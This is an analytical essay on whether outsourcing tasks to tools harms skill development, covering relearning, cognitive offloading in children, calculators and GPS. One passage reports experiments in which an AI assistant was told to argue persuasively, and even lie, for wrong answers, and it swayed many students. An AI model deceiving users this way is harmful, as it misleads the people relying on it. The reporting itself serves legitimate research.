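There is good evidence that people often relearn something faster than they learned it the first time, which psychologists call "savings". In one kind of experiment, people steer a cursor that moves at 30 degrees to their hand. They learn to compensate, practise something that seems to erase the learning, and then learn to compensate again. *Prospective errors determine motor learning* defines savings as faster adaptation the second time.

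But not every part of a skill comes back faster. According to *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects*, savings also occur in conditioning and in memory for associations, but in the cursor task only deliberate strategies benefited, and people's automatic adjustments were weaker the second time. *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* likewise found no savings in the most persistent part of the memory. If writing works the same way, someone who returns to it after years of outsourcing might soon remember how to plan an argument but take longer to regain fluency. Results about moving a cursor are weak evidence about writing, but the muscle comparison does seem broadly right for adults.

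Savings in relearning do not show that someone who starts late will fail. The closest real test comes from people who learned to read only as adults. *The ex-illiterate brain* reports that these late learners used different brain areas from people who had learned as children, with more activity in the right parietal lobe when they read words. The paper takes this as support for a critical period, which it defines as the best moment for acquiring an ability. Vision research uses a stricter definition, under which the late learners are evidence against a critical period unless their reading could never become normal. The groups were also small.

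Other research suggests that late readers can have lasting difficulties. Kolinsky and Tossonian (2022), in *Phonological and orthographic processing in basic literacy adults and dyslexic children*, compared adults in literacy and basic education classes with children in grades 3 and 4 who read words about as well as the adults did. They expected the adults to have particular trouble with the sounds of words, as dyslexic children do. The results only partly supported this and varied between groups of adults.

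*Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults* is about adults who attended school for years without learning to read adequately. It cites an estimate of 7.5 million in Germany, or 14.5% of adults, and reports that they find learning to read even harder than people with dyslexia do. But many skipped school, had poor teaching or grew up with neglect, so their difficulties may have little to do with starting late. The training-related changes in the title also suggest that adult brains can still adapt to reading.

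The literacy research therefore counts against the claim that people can never learn a skill they missed in childhood. It leaves open whether late learners need more practice or end up less fluent. Comparing them with children cannot easily settle this, because adults often have less time to study, and whatever kept them from learning as children may still affect them.

### The same habit at two levels of skill

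A simple model with invented numbers shows how two people can be affected differently without any sensitive period. Let S be skill, from 0 for none to 1 for complete mastery, and let p be the share of tasks a person does unaided. Skill changes over time according to

dS/dt = g·p·(1 − S) − f·S

The first term is learning, which slows as less remains to learn, and the second is forgetting. Suppose the learning rate g is 0.05 a week and the forgetting rate f is 0.005. The beginner starts at 0 and the expert at 0.90, and both do a fifth of their tasks unaided, so p = 0.2. In the first week, the beginner gains about 0.01. The expert gains 0.001 from practice but forgets 0.0045, and so ends the week slightly less skilled.

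| | Skill at start | After 100 weeks, a fifth of tasks unaided | After 100 weeks, all tasks unaided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

Compared with doing the work themselves, outsourcing lowers the beginner's skill by twice as much as the expert's, although she improves throughout and he gets worse. The equation doesn't include age, so a 40-year-old beginner would get exactly the same result as a 14-year-old one. Comparing a 14-year-old beginner with a 40-year-old expert would make a difference in starting skill look like an effect of age. If both kept outsourcing indefinitely, they would end up at the same level, about 0.67.

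If the beginner then does everything unaided for another 50 weeks, she reaches 0.88, close to the 0.91 she would have had without outsourcing. If her learning rate had halved with age before she began to catch up, she would reach only 0.76. In this example, only that 0.12 gap represents a sensitive period. More time would not close it completely, because at the lower learning rate her skill would level off at 0.83 even with full practice.

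These results depend on the assumptions. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) also leaves out age, and treats skill as a record of unaided work, with recent work counting most. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), AI assistance lowers long-run skill, but people who forget almost nothing still tend to reach the highest level. Likewise, in the invented model, outsourcing most tasks would only delay the beginner if there were no forgetting.

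Park and colleagues reach a much bleaker conclusion, describing the complete loss of a skill as nearly irreversible. In their equation, practice helps in proportion to the skill a person already has, so someone with almost no skill learns very slowly. They estimate the recovery time as 1/(αε), where α is the learning rate and ε, set at 0.01, allows for learning from scratch. With a learning rate of 0.05 a week, that is 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years, but the estimate leaves out how learning speeds up as skill grows. Solving their equation for someone who starts at zero and stops using AI gives about 92 weeks to reach a skill of 0.5. A beginner who had never used AI would take just as long, so the equation gives no reason to think that outsourcing makes a skill unlearnable.

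Someone could still fail to acquire a skill later for more ordinary reasons. By 25, the girl may have a full-time job and no teacher to read her arguments, and she may have avoided courses and jobs that involve writing because she was bad at it. In the model, her learning rate would be the same, but she would get hardly any practice.

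## How people learn to judge when they need help

How much practice a 14-year-old loses to an AI assistant depends on a choice she makes at the start of each essay: whether to try it herself first. Psychologists who study cognitive offloading have examined choices like this, mostly with simple memory and counting tasks. The choice has roughly five steps:

- She estimates her own chance of doing the task well.
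- She estimates the tool's chance.
- She considers how much effort each option would take.
- She chooses.
- She sees how it went and adjusts her estimates for next time.

When only performance matters, the best choice between memory and reminders is easy to calculate. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which people earn 10 points for each instruction they remember unaided and fewer points for each one they carry out with a reminder. Someone who remembers 55% of the instructions unaided earns an average of 5.5 points per instruction (0.55 × 10). If she never misses one with reminders, she should use them when they earn 6 points each and rely on memory when they earn 5.

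When an essay is set for practice, a student deciding whether to use an assistant should also consider what she would learn by writing it herself. If she compares only the likely quality of the two essays, the assistant's will win nearly every time, and the better she knows her own limits, the surer she will be about letting it write them. The main experiments on children's offloading test whether children use a tool when it makes a task easier. They leave out what children would learn by doing the task unaided, so they cover only part of knowing when to do without an assistant.

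### Knowing one's own ability

People's confidence in their ability affects how much they offload, even when they misjudge that ability. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, people's confidence in their memory was unrelated to its accuracy but still predicted how many reminders they set. In another, people who received easier practice or more flattering feedback became more confident and relied less on reminders, although their memory was no better. A student who underrates herself might therefore rely on an assistant much more than an equally able classmate.

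Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. A student who gets 70% of her answers right and says she is 70% sure of each is well calibrated overall, but she can't tell which answers to check. Most of the experiments on adolescents measure whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. This is hard to compare across ages, because people who are better at a task also tend to know when they are right.

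In *The development of metacognitive ability in adolescence*, Weil, Fleming and colleagues (2013) showed 28 adolescents aged 11 to 17 and 28 adults aged 19 to 41 two brief displays of striped patches. Participants said which display contained a patch that stood out, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The computer kept adjusting the contrast to make the task equally hard for everyone, so that each person was right about 71% of the time. Among the adolescents, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better with age (a correlation of 0.38), though with so few participants the correlation only just reached statistical significance. Among the adults, it did not change significantly with age.

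Moses-Payne, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice*, place most of the improvement earlier. They tested 107 pupils from London schools, aged 8 to 9, 12 to 13 or 16 to 17. The pupils judged which of two colours of cartoon alien was more common, again with the difficulty adjusted for each person. Confidence tracked accuracy better in the teenagers than in the children, but the two teenage groups hardly differed. The 12- and 13-year-olds were also more confident than either other group, though no more accurate.

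The study included no adults, and studies of adults have produced conflicting results. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* reports that the ability to tell whether a quick visual judgement was right is stable from age 18 to 83, while Palmer, David and Fleming (2014), in *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency*, found that it declines across adulthood. In either case, a typical 16-year-old is probably about as good at this as a typical 40-year-old.

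People who are good at judging their own perception or memory may not be as good at judging whether an essay has answered its strongest objection. Moses-Payne and colleagues cite research in which people's insight into what they see was weakly related, or unrelated, to their insight into what they remember. Weil and colleagues mention an earlier study, closer to schoolwork, in which adults judged their own performance on reasoning problems more accurately than 13- to 15-year-olds did. That study did not make the problems equally hard for both groups, so the adults' judgments may have been more accurate because they were better at the problems. Questionnaire results are mixed. *Development of Metacognition in Adolescence* found a gradual improvement through the teens, but notes that some earlier questionnaire studies found none.

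Making a task equally hard for everyone also removes the difference in skill between beginners and experienced writers, which matters a lot at school. The visual experiments can show that a teenager's self-monitoring is nearly mature, but they provide very little evidence of how well she can judge a kind of work she has just started to learn.

### Acting on that knowledge

Young children often know that a task is hard but still don't adjust how they use help. *Development of Children's Use of External Reminders for Hard-to-Remember Intentions* (Redshaw, Vandersee and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of 63 children aged between 6.9 and 13.0 years. In this type of task, children drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but must remember to drag one or three special circles to a different side. They can set a reminder at the start by moving a special circle towards the correct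 side, as someone might leave an umbrella by the front door.

Children of all ages predicted that they would forget more when they had to remember three circles rather than one. But according to Gilbert and colleagues, children under 9 set reminders as often for one circle as for three. Children aged 11 and over set many more for three, as adults had done in an earlier experiment. Redshaw and colleagues suggest that the younger children had metacognitive knowledge but lacked metacognitive control, the ability to act on it.

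The age at which children start to use help selectively depends on the task. Dicken, Suddendorf and colleagues gave children a limited number of tokens for marking locations they would have to find. Children aged 8 and 9 allotted more tokens to the difficult rounds in advance, while 6- and 7-year-olds did so only in retrospect. Gilbert and colleagues describe an easier memory task in which even 4-year-olds set reminders selectively once someone had shown them how, though only older children thought of the idea themselves.

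Armitage, Bulley and Redshaw (2020), in *Developmental origins of cognitive offloading*, tested 258 children aged 4 to 11 in two experiments with a turntable. In the second, 132 children looked at a sheet of 16 stick figures, sometimes upside down, and counted either the blue faces or the raised arms. Turning an upside-down sheet the right way up makes the arms easier to count but makes no difference to the faces. The share of children who turned the sheet only when it helped rose steadily:

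| Age | Turned the sheet only when it helped |
|---|---|
| 4–5 | 12% |
| 6–7 | 24% |
| 8–9 | 38% |
| 10–11 | 63% |

Even at 10 and 11, more than a third of children either turned the sheet when turning it was useless or never turned it. In the first experiment, 126 children compared a tilted figure with an upright one. Thirty-six tilted their heads at least once, but this did not make them more accurate. Armitage and colleagues point out that adults make similar mistakes.

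These experiments stop at or before the early teens. In *Cognitive offloading bias in primary and secondary school students*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested pupils up to age 15 on memorising pairs of words. Compared with the best strategy, primary pupils relied too much on memory and secondary pupils relied too much on reminders. Adults in Gilbert's experiments also tend to set more reminders than they should. Children evidently get better at noticing when a tool would help and then, sometime before 15, start using it when they would do better without it.

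Sun and colleagues' second experiment linked primary pupils' bias to how accurately they monitored their own memory. The researchers report no such link for secondary pupils, so poor memory monitoring may not be why teenagers overuse reminders.

People may also set too many reminders because they dislike effort. Gilbert and colleagues describe a group of adults who set too many even though they overestimated their memory, so a lack of confidence can't explain the excess. When researchers paid people for good performance, the excess shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that people set reminders partly to avoid the effort of remembering. If teenagers are similar, an assistant will tempt them much more than a reminder does, because it saves two hours of writing instead of a few seconds of concentration.

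For most everyday purposes, overusing reminders does little harm. In one of Gilbert's experiments, people forgot about 45% of what they had to do when they relied on memory and only about 5% with reminders. Adam Bulley, who worked on the Redshaw study, thinks adults should help children offload more, for example by putting a timetable of chores on a child's bedroom door (University of Queensland, 2018). That is sensible advice for chores, which nobody sets to train a child's memory, but it doesn't carry over to essays, which are set to develop the skills a student would be offloading.

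### Judging the source of help

Deciding well also requires some idea of how reliable the help is. In half of the main trials in the alien experiment, a "space advisor" recommended an answer after the pupils had given their own, and they could then change it. The advisor was right 70% of the time, about as often as the pupils. When the advisor disagreed with them, the 8- and 9-year-olds were about as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice. Teenagers were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

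Moses-Payne and colleagues attribute this to metacognition. Pupils whose confidence tracked their accuracy were better at resisting false advice, and once the analysis accounted for this, age no longer had a significant effect. The explanation is plausible, but the study tested each pupil at only one age, and its sample may have been too small for that kind of analysis. The difference between the 16- to 17-year-olds and the children was not significant on its own. The experimenters also described the advisor as human, and it only showed a picture of an alien, whereas a chatbot can give reasons. A student who knows little about the topic may find bad reasons convincing.

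Children's ideas of a trustworthy chatbot also seem to change with age. In a study by Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots and chose how confident, open and formal they should sound. Those aged 10 to 13 chose more confident chatbots than those aged 14 to 18. Younger students tended to consider a chatbot trustworthy if it did what its maker intended. Some who had deliberately built one to give wrong answers called it trustworthy because it did so. Older students were more likely to want a chatbot to be open about its limits and to sound only as sure as it should.

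The comparison between age groups is tentative because only 24 of the learners were aged 10 to 13 and 15 were aged 14 to 18, and the groups attended different workshops. Students may also treat a chatbot's answers differently from how they say people should. Earlier research that Ozturk and colleagues review shows no simple trend with age. In one study, older children were less likely than younger ones to treat machines as people but more likely to trust information from them. In another, schoolchildren were more sceptical than adults of robots that made mistakes, and their scepticism increased with age.

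### Learning from the result

People could correct all of these judgements through experience, if they learned from it when a tool had helped. A common fear is that a child who gets used to a tool will instead use it whether or not it helps. Some evidence from adults supports this. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people had to use reminders and others had to rely on memory. When both groups could then choose, they tended to stay with what they had been doing.

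Armitage, Jones and Redshaw (2025), in *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload Indiscriminately*, looked for the same habit in 128 children aged 6 to 9. They used the sheets of stick figures again, always upside down. For the first eight trials, half of the children had to turn every sheet the right way up, even when they were counting faces, and the other half could not turn any. For the next eight, all the children could choose. The earlier rule made no difference among the 6- and 7-year-olds. The 8- and 9-year-olds who had been made to turn every sheet became more selective than those who could not turn any, turning sheets more often to count arms but no more often to count faces.

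This result counts against the simple version of the fear, at least over a few minutes. But turning the sheet did not make the children more accurate or save them time overall, so Armitage and colleagues suggest that the children may have done it to think less. The study included no adolescents. It also gave the children an unusually clear lesson, since turning the sheet doesn't help with counting blue faces. An assistant is rarely useless in that way, because it will improve most of a 14-year-old's essays, including the ones she should have written herself.

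People also find it hard to learn from experience when an assistant is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, three of them with psychology undergraduates with an average age of about 21. In the third, students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, and many of them then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of.

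| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students never saw the correct answers | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

The difference in the bottom row was not statistically significant. Without feedback, students showed no sign of trusting the reliable assistant more than the one that had misled them four times. Across the experiments, their trust generally started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Conversation made students more likely to accept a wrong answer. Overall, the assistant persuaded 42% of the students who talked to it, while a one-line hint with the same wrong answer persuaded 17%.

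In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated the assistant that was always wrong as less accurate than the one that was always right, but the two persuaded them about equally often, 89% and 90% of the time. This may be the same gap between knowing and acting that Redshaw and colleagues found in children under 9.

The assistant in these experiments was told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to lie, so ordinary assistants probably mislead people much less often. The finding that people need feedback to judge an assistant is more likely to apply to ordinary ones. If undergraduates can't tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one without feedback, a teenager's misplaced trust may have more to do with missing feedback than with age. Nobody has yet run these experiments on younger teenagers.

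Schoolwork often gives a student the wrong feedback about when to ask for help. If an AI assistant writes her essay and she gets a good mark, she learns that asking it was a good decision. She may not find out what she failed to learn until an exam several weeks later, and by then she may not connect the gap to the essay.

### "Metacognitive laziness"

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) introduced the term "metacognitive laziness" for learners' reliance on AI to do the planning and checking they should do themselves. According to Yan and colleagues, the paper reports a randomised study of undergraduates writing argumentative essays. Students who used ChatGPT evaluated their work less and did less to work out what the task required than students who had help from a human expert or a checklist.

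The word "laziness" implies a motive. The students may have checked less because ChatGPT was checking for them, or because they thought its suggestions needed less work. Counting what students do while they have the tool can't show whether they check less when they later write alone. An experienced adult might also check less while using it, without losing the ability to check. The study did not include school pupils, so it can't show whether they are more susceptible.

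*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their longer-term habits. Those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less desire to understand and less critical thinking in their courses. More experience with AI, or more years at university, did not protect them. The students reported on themselves at one point in time, and those who already disliked reflecting on their work may have been more drawn to AI. Still, the results give little reason to expect teenagers to learn to use assistants well just by using them a lot.

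### Training people to choose well

A small amount of training can improve people's choices about when to use reminders. In the first experiment in Ngai and Gilbert's *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), 164 people aged 18 to 79 did a memory task. During five practice trials, half of them predicted how well they would remember and then saw how well they had done. Afterwards, they judged their memory more accurately than the others, and their choices between memory and reminders were closer to the best strategy. The training had the same effects in a second experiment with 416 people, where making predictions without feedback did not help.

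Better self-knowledge does not always change behaviour. In an earlier experiment, nine training trials improved people's calibration, but they still set too many reminders. Ngai and Gilbert used a more sensitive version of the task and paid a bonus to the top-scoring half of participants to motivate them to choose well. Their study can't show which of these changes mattered.

A teacher could adapt the method by asking students to predict how they will do on a short test without the assistant, then giving it to them. The result would show them what they had learned, which the mark on an assisted essay can't. It is unknown whether this would change how teenagers use an assistant. It probably wouldn't if only the essay counted towards their grade, because a student who wanted the best mark would still have good reason to let the assistant write it, even if she knew exactly how well she wrote.

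## Calculators and arithmetic skill

In 1974, a basic pocket calculator cost nearly $50 and very few classrooms had one. Prices fell so fast that within a few years almost every American home had a calculator, as Ellington recounts in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (2000). But in 1982, fewer than 20% of elementary teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons, and many seem to have feared that calculators would do more harm than good. Researchers have had about fifty years to test that fear, much longer than they have had to study AI assistants.

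A calculator takes over less of the work than an assistant does. Suppose a 12-year-old has to find the cost of flooring a hall that measures 12 metres by 15, at £23 a square metre. The calculator can multiply 12 by 15 and then by 23 to give £4,140, but the pupil has to work out that she should multiply. If she adds 12 and 15 before multiplying by 23, she gets £621, which is the wrong cost even though the calculator's arithmetic is correct.

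She also has to judge whether the answer is plausible. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* gives the example of 4271.3 × 289.6. Nobody would do this in their head, but a pupil should know that it is roughly 4,000 × 300, or 1,200,000. If the display shows about 123,000, she has pressed a wrong key. To notice this, she needs to know 4 × 3 and how many zeros to put after the 12, so checking a calculator's answer takes some of the arithmetic that the calculator replaces.

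### Seventy-nine reports and the fourth grade

Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 research reports on calculators in schools. The reports dated from 1969 to 1982 and were mostly doctoral dissertations. They compared pupils who used calculators with pupils who studied the same material without them, and they covered grades 3 to 9 (roughly ages 8 to 15) best. Hembree and Donald Dessart published the results in a 1986 journal article that people who write about calculators still cite.

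When calculators accompanied ordinary teaching, pupils of average ability got better at both exercises and word problems with paper and pencil alone. Pupils of low or high ability did no better or worse on these tests, and calculators did not significantly affect understanding of mathematical concepts at any ability level.

The exception was Grade 4, when pupils are 9 or 10, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. One possible reason is that American schools generally expected pupils to master their multiplication tables in that grade, so calculators replaced practice when it mattered most. The pupils' young age alone does not explain this well, because Hembree found no such harm in Grade 3.

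Hembree's finding of harm in Grade 4 might also be a fluke. It rests only on those of the 79 reports that tested fourth-graders, and examining a dozen grades separately gives a fair chance of finding one bad result by luck. Two later reviews did not find the same harm, but neither looked at fourth-graders closely enough to rule it out. Ellington describes a 1997 update by Brian Smith, which combined 24 newer studies and found that calculators had a positive effect in Grade 3 and no significant effect in Grades 4 to 6. Smith missed several important studies. Ellington's analysis put kindergarten to Grade 5 together and found a gain in basic skills of 0.07 of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from zero. That average came from only seven results, and most of the studies Ellington analyzed involved much older pupils.

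### Tests with and without the calculator

Ellington combined 53 studies from 1983 to June 2000 and separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. The table gives the results for computation, the skill that a calculator replaces. The figures are in standard deviations, and a positive figure favours the pupils who had used calculators in lessons. A gain of 0.30 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

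| Pupils | Test without calculators | Test with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Below-average ability | +0.30 | +0.51 |
| Mixed ability | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.32 (includes a few high-ability results) |
| Above-average ability | −0.31 (results too inconsistent for a reliable average) | counted with mixed ability |
| All who used graphing calculators | −0.27 | +0.09 (not significant) |

Only the left-hand column measures unaided performance. Ellington concludes from the results as a whole that calculators will not hinder pupils' skills. This seems right for a typical mixed class, where the figure is slightly above zero.

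In Ellington's meta-analysis, pupils who used graphing calculators, which draw curves as well as do arithmetic, were significantly worse at computation when tested without them. That average came from only four results, and Ellington calculated that adding two studies that found no effect would make it non-significant. The average for high-ability pupils was also negative, though results varied widely between studies. These pupils may have had more paper-and-pencil fluency to lose, but Ellington's data can't show whether this explains the result.

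On problem-solving tests taken without calculators, pupils who had used them in lessons scored slightly higher, by 0.12 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). This is roughly what one would expect, since pupils with calculators still practised deciding which calculation to do, and they may have had time for more problems.

It is harder to tell whether long use has a different effect from short use, because Ellington's main results separate pupils by ability and stage of school and average a month of use together with a year. Pupils used calculators for more than 30 days in nearly 60% of the studies, and in some for as long as 650 school days, about three and a half years. In seven studies, pupils had no lessons with calculators before the test.

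The evidence is thinnest on lasting learning. Only three of the 53 studies tested pupils again after a gap, which ranged from two to twelve weeks. Pupils who had used calculators in lessons scored 0.14 of a standard deviation lower on basic skills without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No study provided usable results on whether pupils could apply their skills to new kinds of task without a calculator.

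### Working out the answer or reading it

In a 2008 paper, the psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson and her student Alexander Kmicikewycz examined one way a calculator might interfere with learning. They gave third-graders, who are usually 8 or 9, a class period of multiplication practice. Some children worked out each answer themselves, while others read it from a calculator. All the children used a calculator to check their answers. They then took a test that included multiplication problems they had not practised.

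Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* reports that among children who knew few multiplication facts, those who had worked out the answers did better on the test than those who had read them off a calculator. This advantage was smaller for children who already knew more facts, and for those who knew a fair number, practising with the calculator neither helped nor harmed.

During practice, the children with calculators completed more problems and made fewer mistakes. A teacher watching the lesson could easily have concluded that they were learning more.

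The difference probably comes from what each child does with a problem such as 7 × 6. A girl who doesn't know the answer might start from 7 × 5 and add another 7, which gives her practice at a method she can use again for 8 × 6. She gets no such practice if she reads 42 from a calculator. A classmate who already knows the answer has much less to gain from working it out. This doesn't contradict the expertise reversal effect, because a calculator gives beginners an answer without explaining it.

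These children were all in the same grade, so age cannot explain why the calculator held back some and not others. They differed in how much multiplication they knew. Across a whole school, the same pattern would look like an effect of age. Suppose that reading answers from a calculator lowers a child's score by 10 marks if she doesn't know her tables and has no effect if she does. If 70% of third-graders and 10% of sixth-graders don't know their tables, the average loss would be 7 marks in Grade 3 and 1 mark in Grade 6. A researcher who compared only the two grades' averages would conclude that younger children are seven times as vulnerable, although age has no effect of its own in this invented example.

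The experiment did not compare children of different ages with the same knowledge, so it doesn't rule out an effect of age. Children who knew more multiplication may also have differed in other ways, such as how well they concentrated. The experiment lasted a single class period, so it cannot show what happens to a child who reads answers from a calculator for a year.

Ellington's results seem to point the other way, because low-ability pupils gained the most from calculators even on tests without them. But "low ability" in those studies meant weaker than other pupils, and many of the pupils were in high school, where a 15-year-old who is bad at algebra may still know 7 × 6. Also, in about two-thirds of the studies, teachers used calculators to help teach new ideas, whereas in the third-grade experiment calculators supplied the facts that the children were supposed to learn. Together, the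 two sets of results suggest that the risk depends on whether the pupil already has the skill that the tool replaces, and that age and general ability are rough guides to this.

### What teachers did with the calculators

In nearly all of this research, teachers decided when pupils used calculators and also taught them other methods. The most recent full review, *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), makes this a condition of its advice. It assessed international research on teaching mathematics to children aged 9 to 14. According to a passage quoted in Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, when teachers integrate calculators with mental and other methods, they can be very effective in developing pupils' ability to calculate without one. Pupils taught this way are also likely to regulate their own use of calculators,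 using them less often but to better effect. Hodgen and colleagues rate the strength of this evidence as high.

The Education Endowment Foundation describes one such lesson, in which pupils use a calculator to find different ways to work out 12 × 15, such as 10 × 15 plus two more fifteens, or 6 × 30. They then try the same methods in their heads on similar problems and see whether they can beat the calculator. Using the calculator this way leads pupils to do more arithmetic. The high rating doesn't cover a pupil who uses one at home to finish a page of multiplication and so does less arithmetic.

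Some projects followed pupils for longer. Cambridge Mathematics (2017) summarises this research and reports that an English project, CAN, had no clear overall long-term effect on pupils' results. But its pupils were more likely than others to calculate in their heads afterwards, and they chose more efficient methods. In an Australian project, children with long experience of calculators had a better grasp of number, especially place value. Other studies found that pupils with unrestricted access in class did not seem to rely on calculators. This is some evidence against the fear that children who are free to use a tool whenever they like will use it every time.

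This evidence is weaker than a long experiment would provide. Cambridge Mathematics notes that comparative studies have been limited and that many children have calculators at home, which probably depends on family income. If pupils in the comparison group did their homework with a calculator, the studies compared more use with less use, and any harm or benefit would look smaller than it was. Many of the trials are also 30 to 50 years old, and some of the earliest were small and short. None of the reviews follows pupils into adulthood to see whether those who had calculators early are worse at arithmetic, or compares them with adults who learned arithmetic before using calculators.

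### When schools introduce calculators

The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, in the United States, endorsed calculators before most of this evidence existed. It encouraged their use in 1974, and in 1980 it recommended that mathematics programmes take full advantage of calculators and computers "at all grade levels", as *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986) records. By 2000, the council was calling such technology essential for learning mathematics. But a small 1982 review, which Ellington describes, concluded that elementary pupils should not use calculators at all while learning the basics.

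England has been more divided over calculators. *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn't add up* (Stacey, 2014) described a considerable debate about their use in primary schools. Supporters argued that calculators give pupils time for more interesting problems, while opponents argued that pupils come to depend on them. Ministers banned calculators from the national tests that children take at the end of primary school, at age 10 or 11. The Education Endowment Foundation does not think the ban settles how schools should teach. It points out that pupils should know how to use a dictionary even though they generally don't take one into spelling tests.

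A test without calculators also gives pupils and teachers a regular measure of unaided performance, so a child who has been relying on the calculator finds out before she leaves primary school.

The foundation recommends that primary pupils use calculators in lessons regularly but not every day, and that secondary pupils have them more often so that they can practise deciding when to use one. Rittle-Johnson's advice depends on skill rather than age. It is that children should first learn to calculate answers on their own, and after that a calculator is fine, even for basic multiplication facts.

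In most classrooms the two rules will give the same result, because schools teach multiplication to everyone at about the same age. The results will differ for a 13-year-old who never learned her tables and for an 8-year-old who already knows them. For those two pupils, a five-minute multiplication quiz would be a better guide than age.

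## Satellite navigation, search engines and memory

In most research on calculators, a teacher decided when pupils could use one. People use satellite navigation and search engines without that supervision, so these tools are more like an AI assistant on a teenager's phone. But researchers have studied them almost entirely in adults.

### Following directions and learning the way

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes two ways to learn a route through an unfamiliar town. One is to learn where the landmarks are in relation to each other, which creates a mental map. This depends on the hippocampus, a brain region that is also important for remembering events. The other is to learn a series of actions, such as turning left at the church and right at the garage. This depends on the caudate nucleus, which is involved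 in habits.

A traveller can reach the library by following a fixed series of actions until someone closes a road. She then needs the map, because only the map shows that the library is behind the church and that the next street also leads there.

Turn-by-turn directions from a satellite navigation system, or GPS, also give her a series of actions, but she doesn't have to remember them. She hears "turn left in 200 metres" and turns left, and she can arrive without having noticed the church.

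Dahmani and Bohbot studied whether years of using GPS make people worse at finding their way without it. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. In one maze, the drivers saw paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then rearranged the pairs. A driver who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would now go wrong, while one who had learned that the object was just to the right of the pyramids could still find it.

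Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use noticed fewer landmarks (a correlation of −0.26) and drew less accurate maps (−0.22). Dahmani and Bohbot report significant links on five of 11 measures, but they used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. In a standard two-sided test with 50 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.28 to be significant, and none of the five was that strong.

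About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more at drawing maps (−0.52) and on the second attempt at the rearranged maze (−0.68), which partly measures whether people learn from their mistakes. With so few people, the second figure could plausibly be between −0.91 and −0.10. The researchers had not planned a follow-up, and many of the original drivers had moved away or could not be reached.

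Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS use caused the decline. Their main reason is that heavy users rated their sense of direction no lower than light users did, so they were probably not using GPS to make up for a weakness. But these ratings were a poor guide to how well people navigated. Drivers who rated themselves more highly did worse on the rearranged maze, and in the other maze the ratings were unrelated to every measure. Heavy users could therefore have been worse navigators from the start without knowing it.

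Topete, He and colleagues (2024) found a similar link in *How is GPS used?*, which reports two studies with 249 people in all. In the smaller study, of about 60 people, those who felt more dependent on GPS were worse at learning the layout of a new virtual environment. This result can't show which came first, and each could make the other worse. Someone who is nervous about getting lost may use GPS more, practise less and become more nervous. People also reported using GPS most often to check traffic and arrival times, which they couldn't get from a mental map, and using it less in places they knew. They seem to choose fairly sensibly when to use it, so an hour of GPS use may not replace an hour of navigation.

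Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18 of them:

| Ability | How researchers measured it | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an area | Tasks such as drawing a map or recalling turns | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Sense of direction | Questionnaires | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
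| Wayfinding | Finding, following or retracing a route | +0.07 | −0.28 to +0.41 |

The first two links are small. The third is close to zero, but its interval is so wide that GPS could considerably harm or improve wayfinding. Miola and colleagues judged 69% of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

In their review, all five studies that asked people how much they used GPS and then tested their knowledge of an area found that heavier users knew less. But the experiments that gave people GPS were split, with two finding that it improved such knowledge, two that it reduced it, and two that it made no difference. If GPS prevented people from learning about places, the effect should appear at least as clearly in the experiments as in the questionnaires. The pattern makes more sense if weak navigators choose to use GPS more. This evidence isn't decisive, because Topete and colleagues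 cite other experiments, in virtual environments, in which a GPS-like aid impaired people's memory for landmarks.

Even a clear result from such experiments would show only that people learned less about one place. A woman who follows directions to the library may not be able to find it again, but she hasn't necessarily become worse at learning her way around towns. Similarly, a student who has an AI assistant summarise a chapter may know less about that chapter without being any worse at reading the next one.

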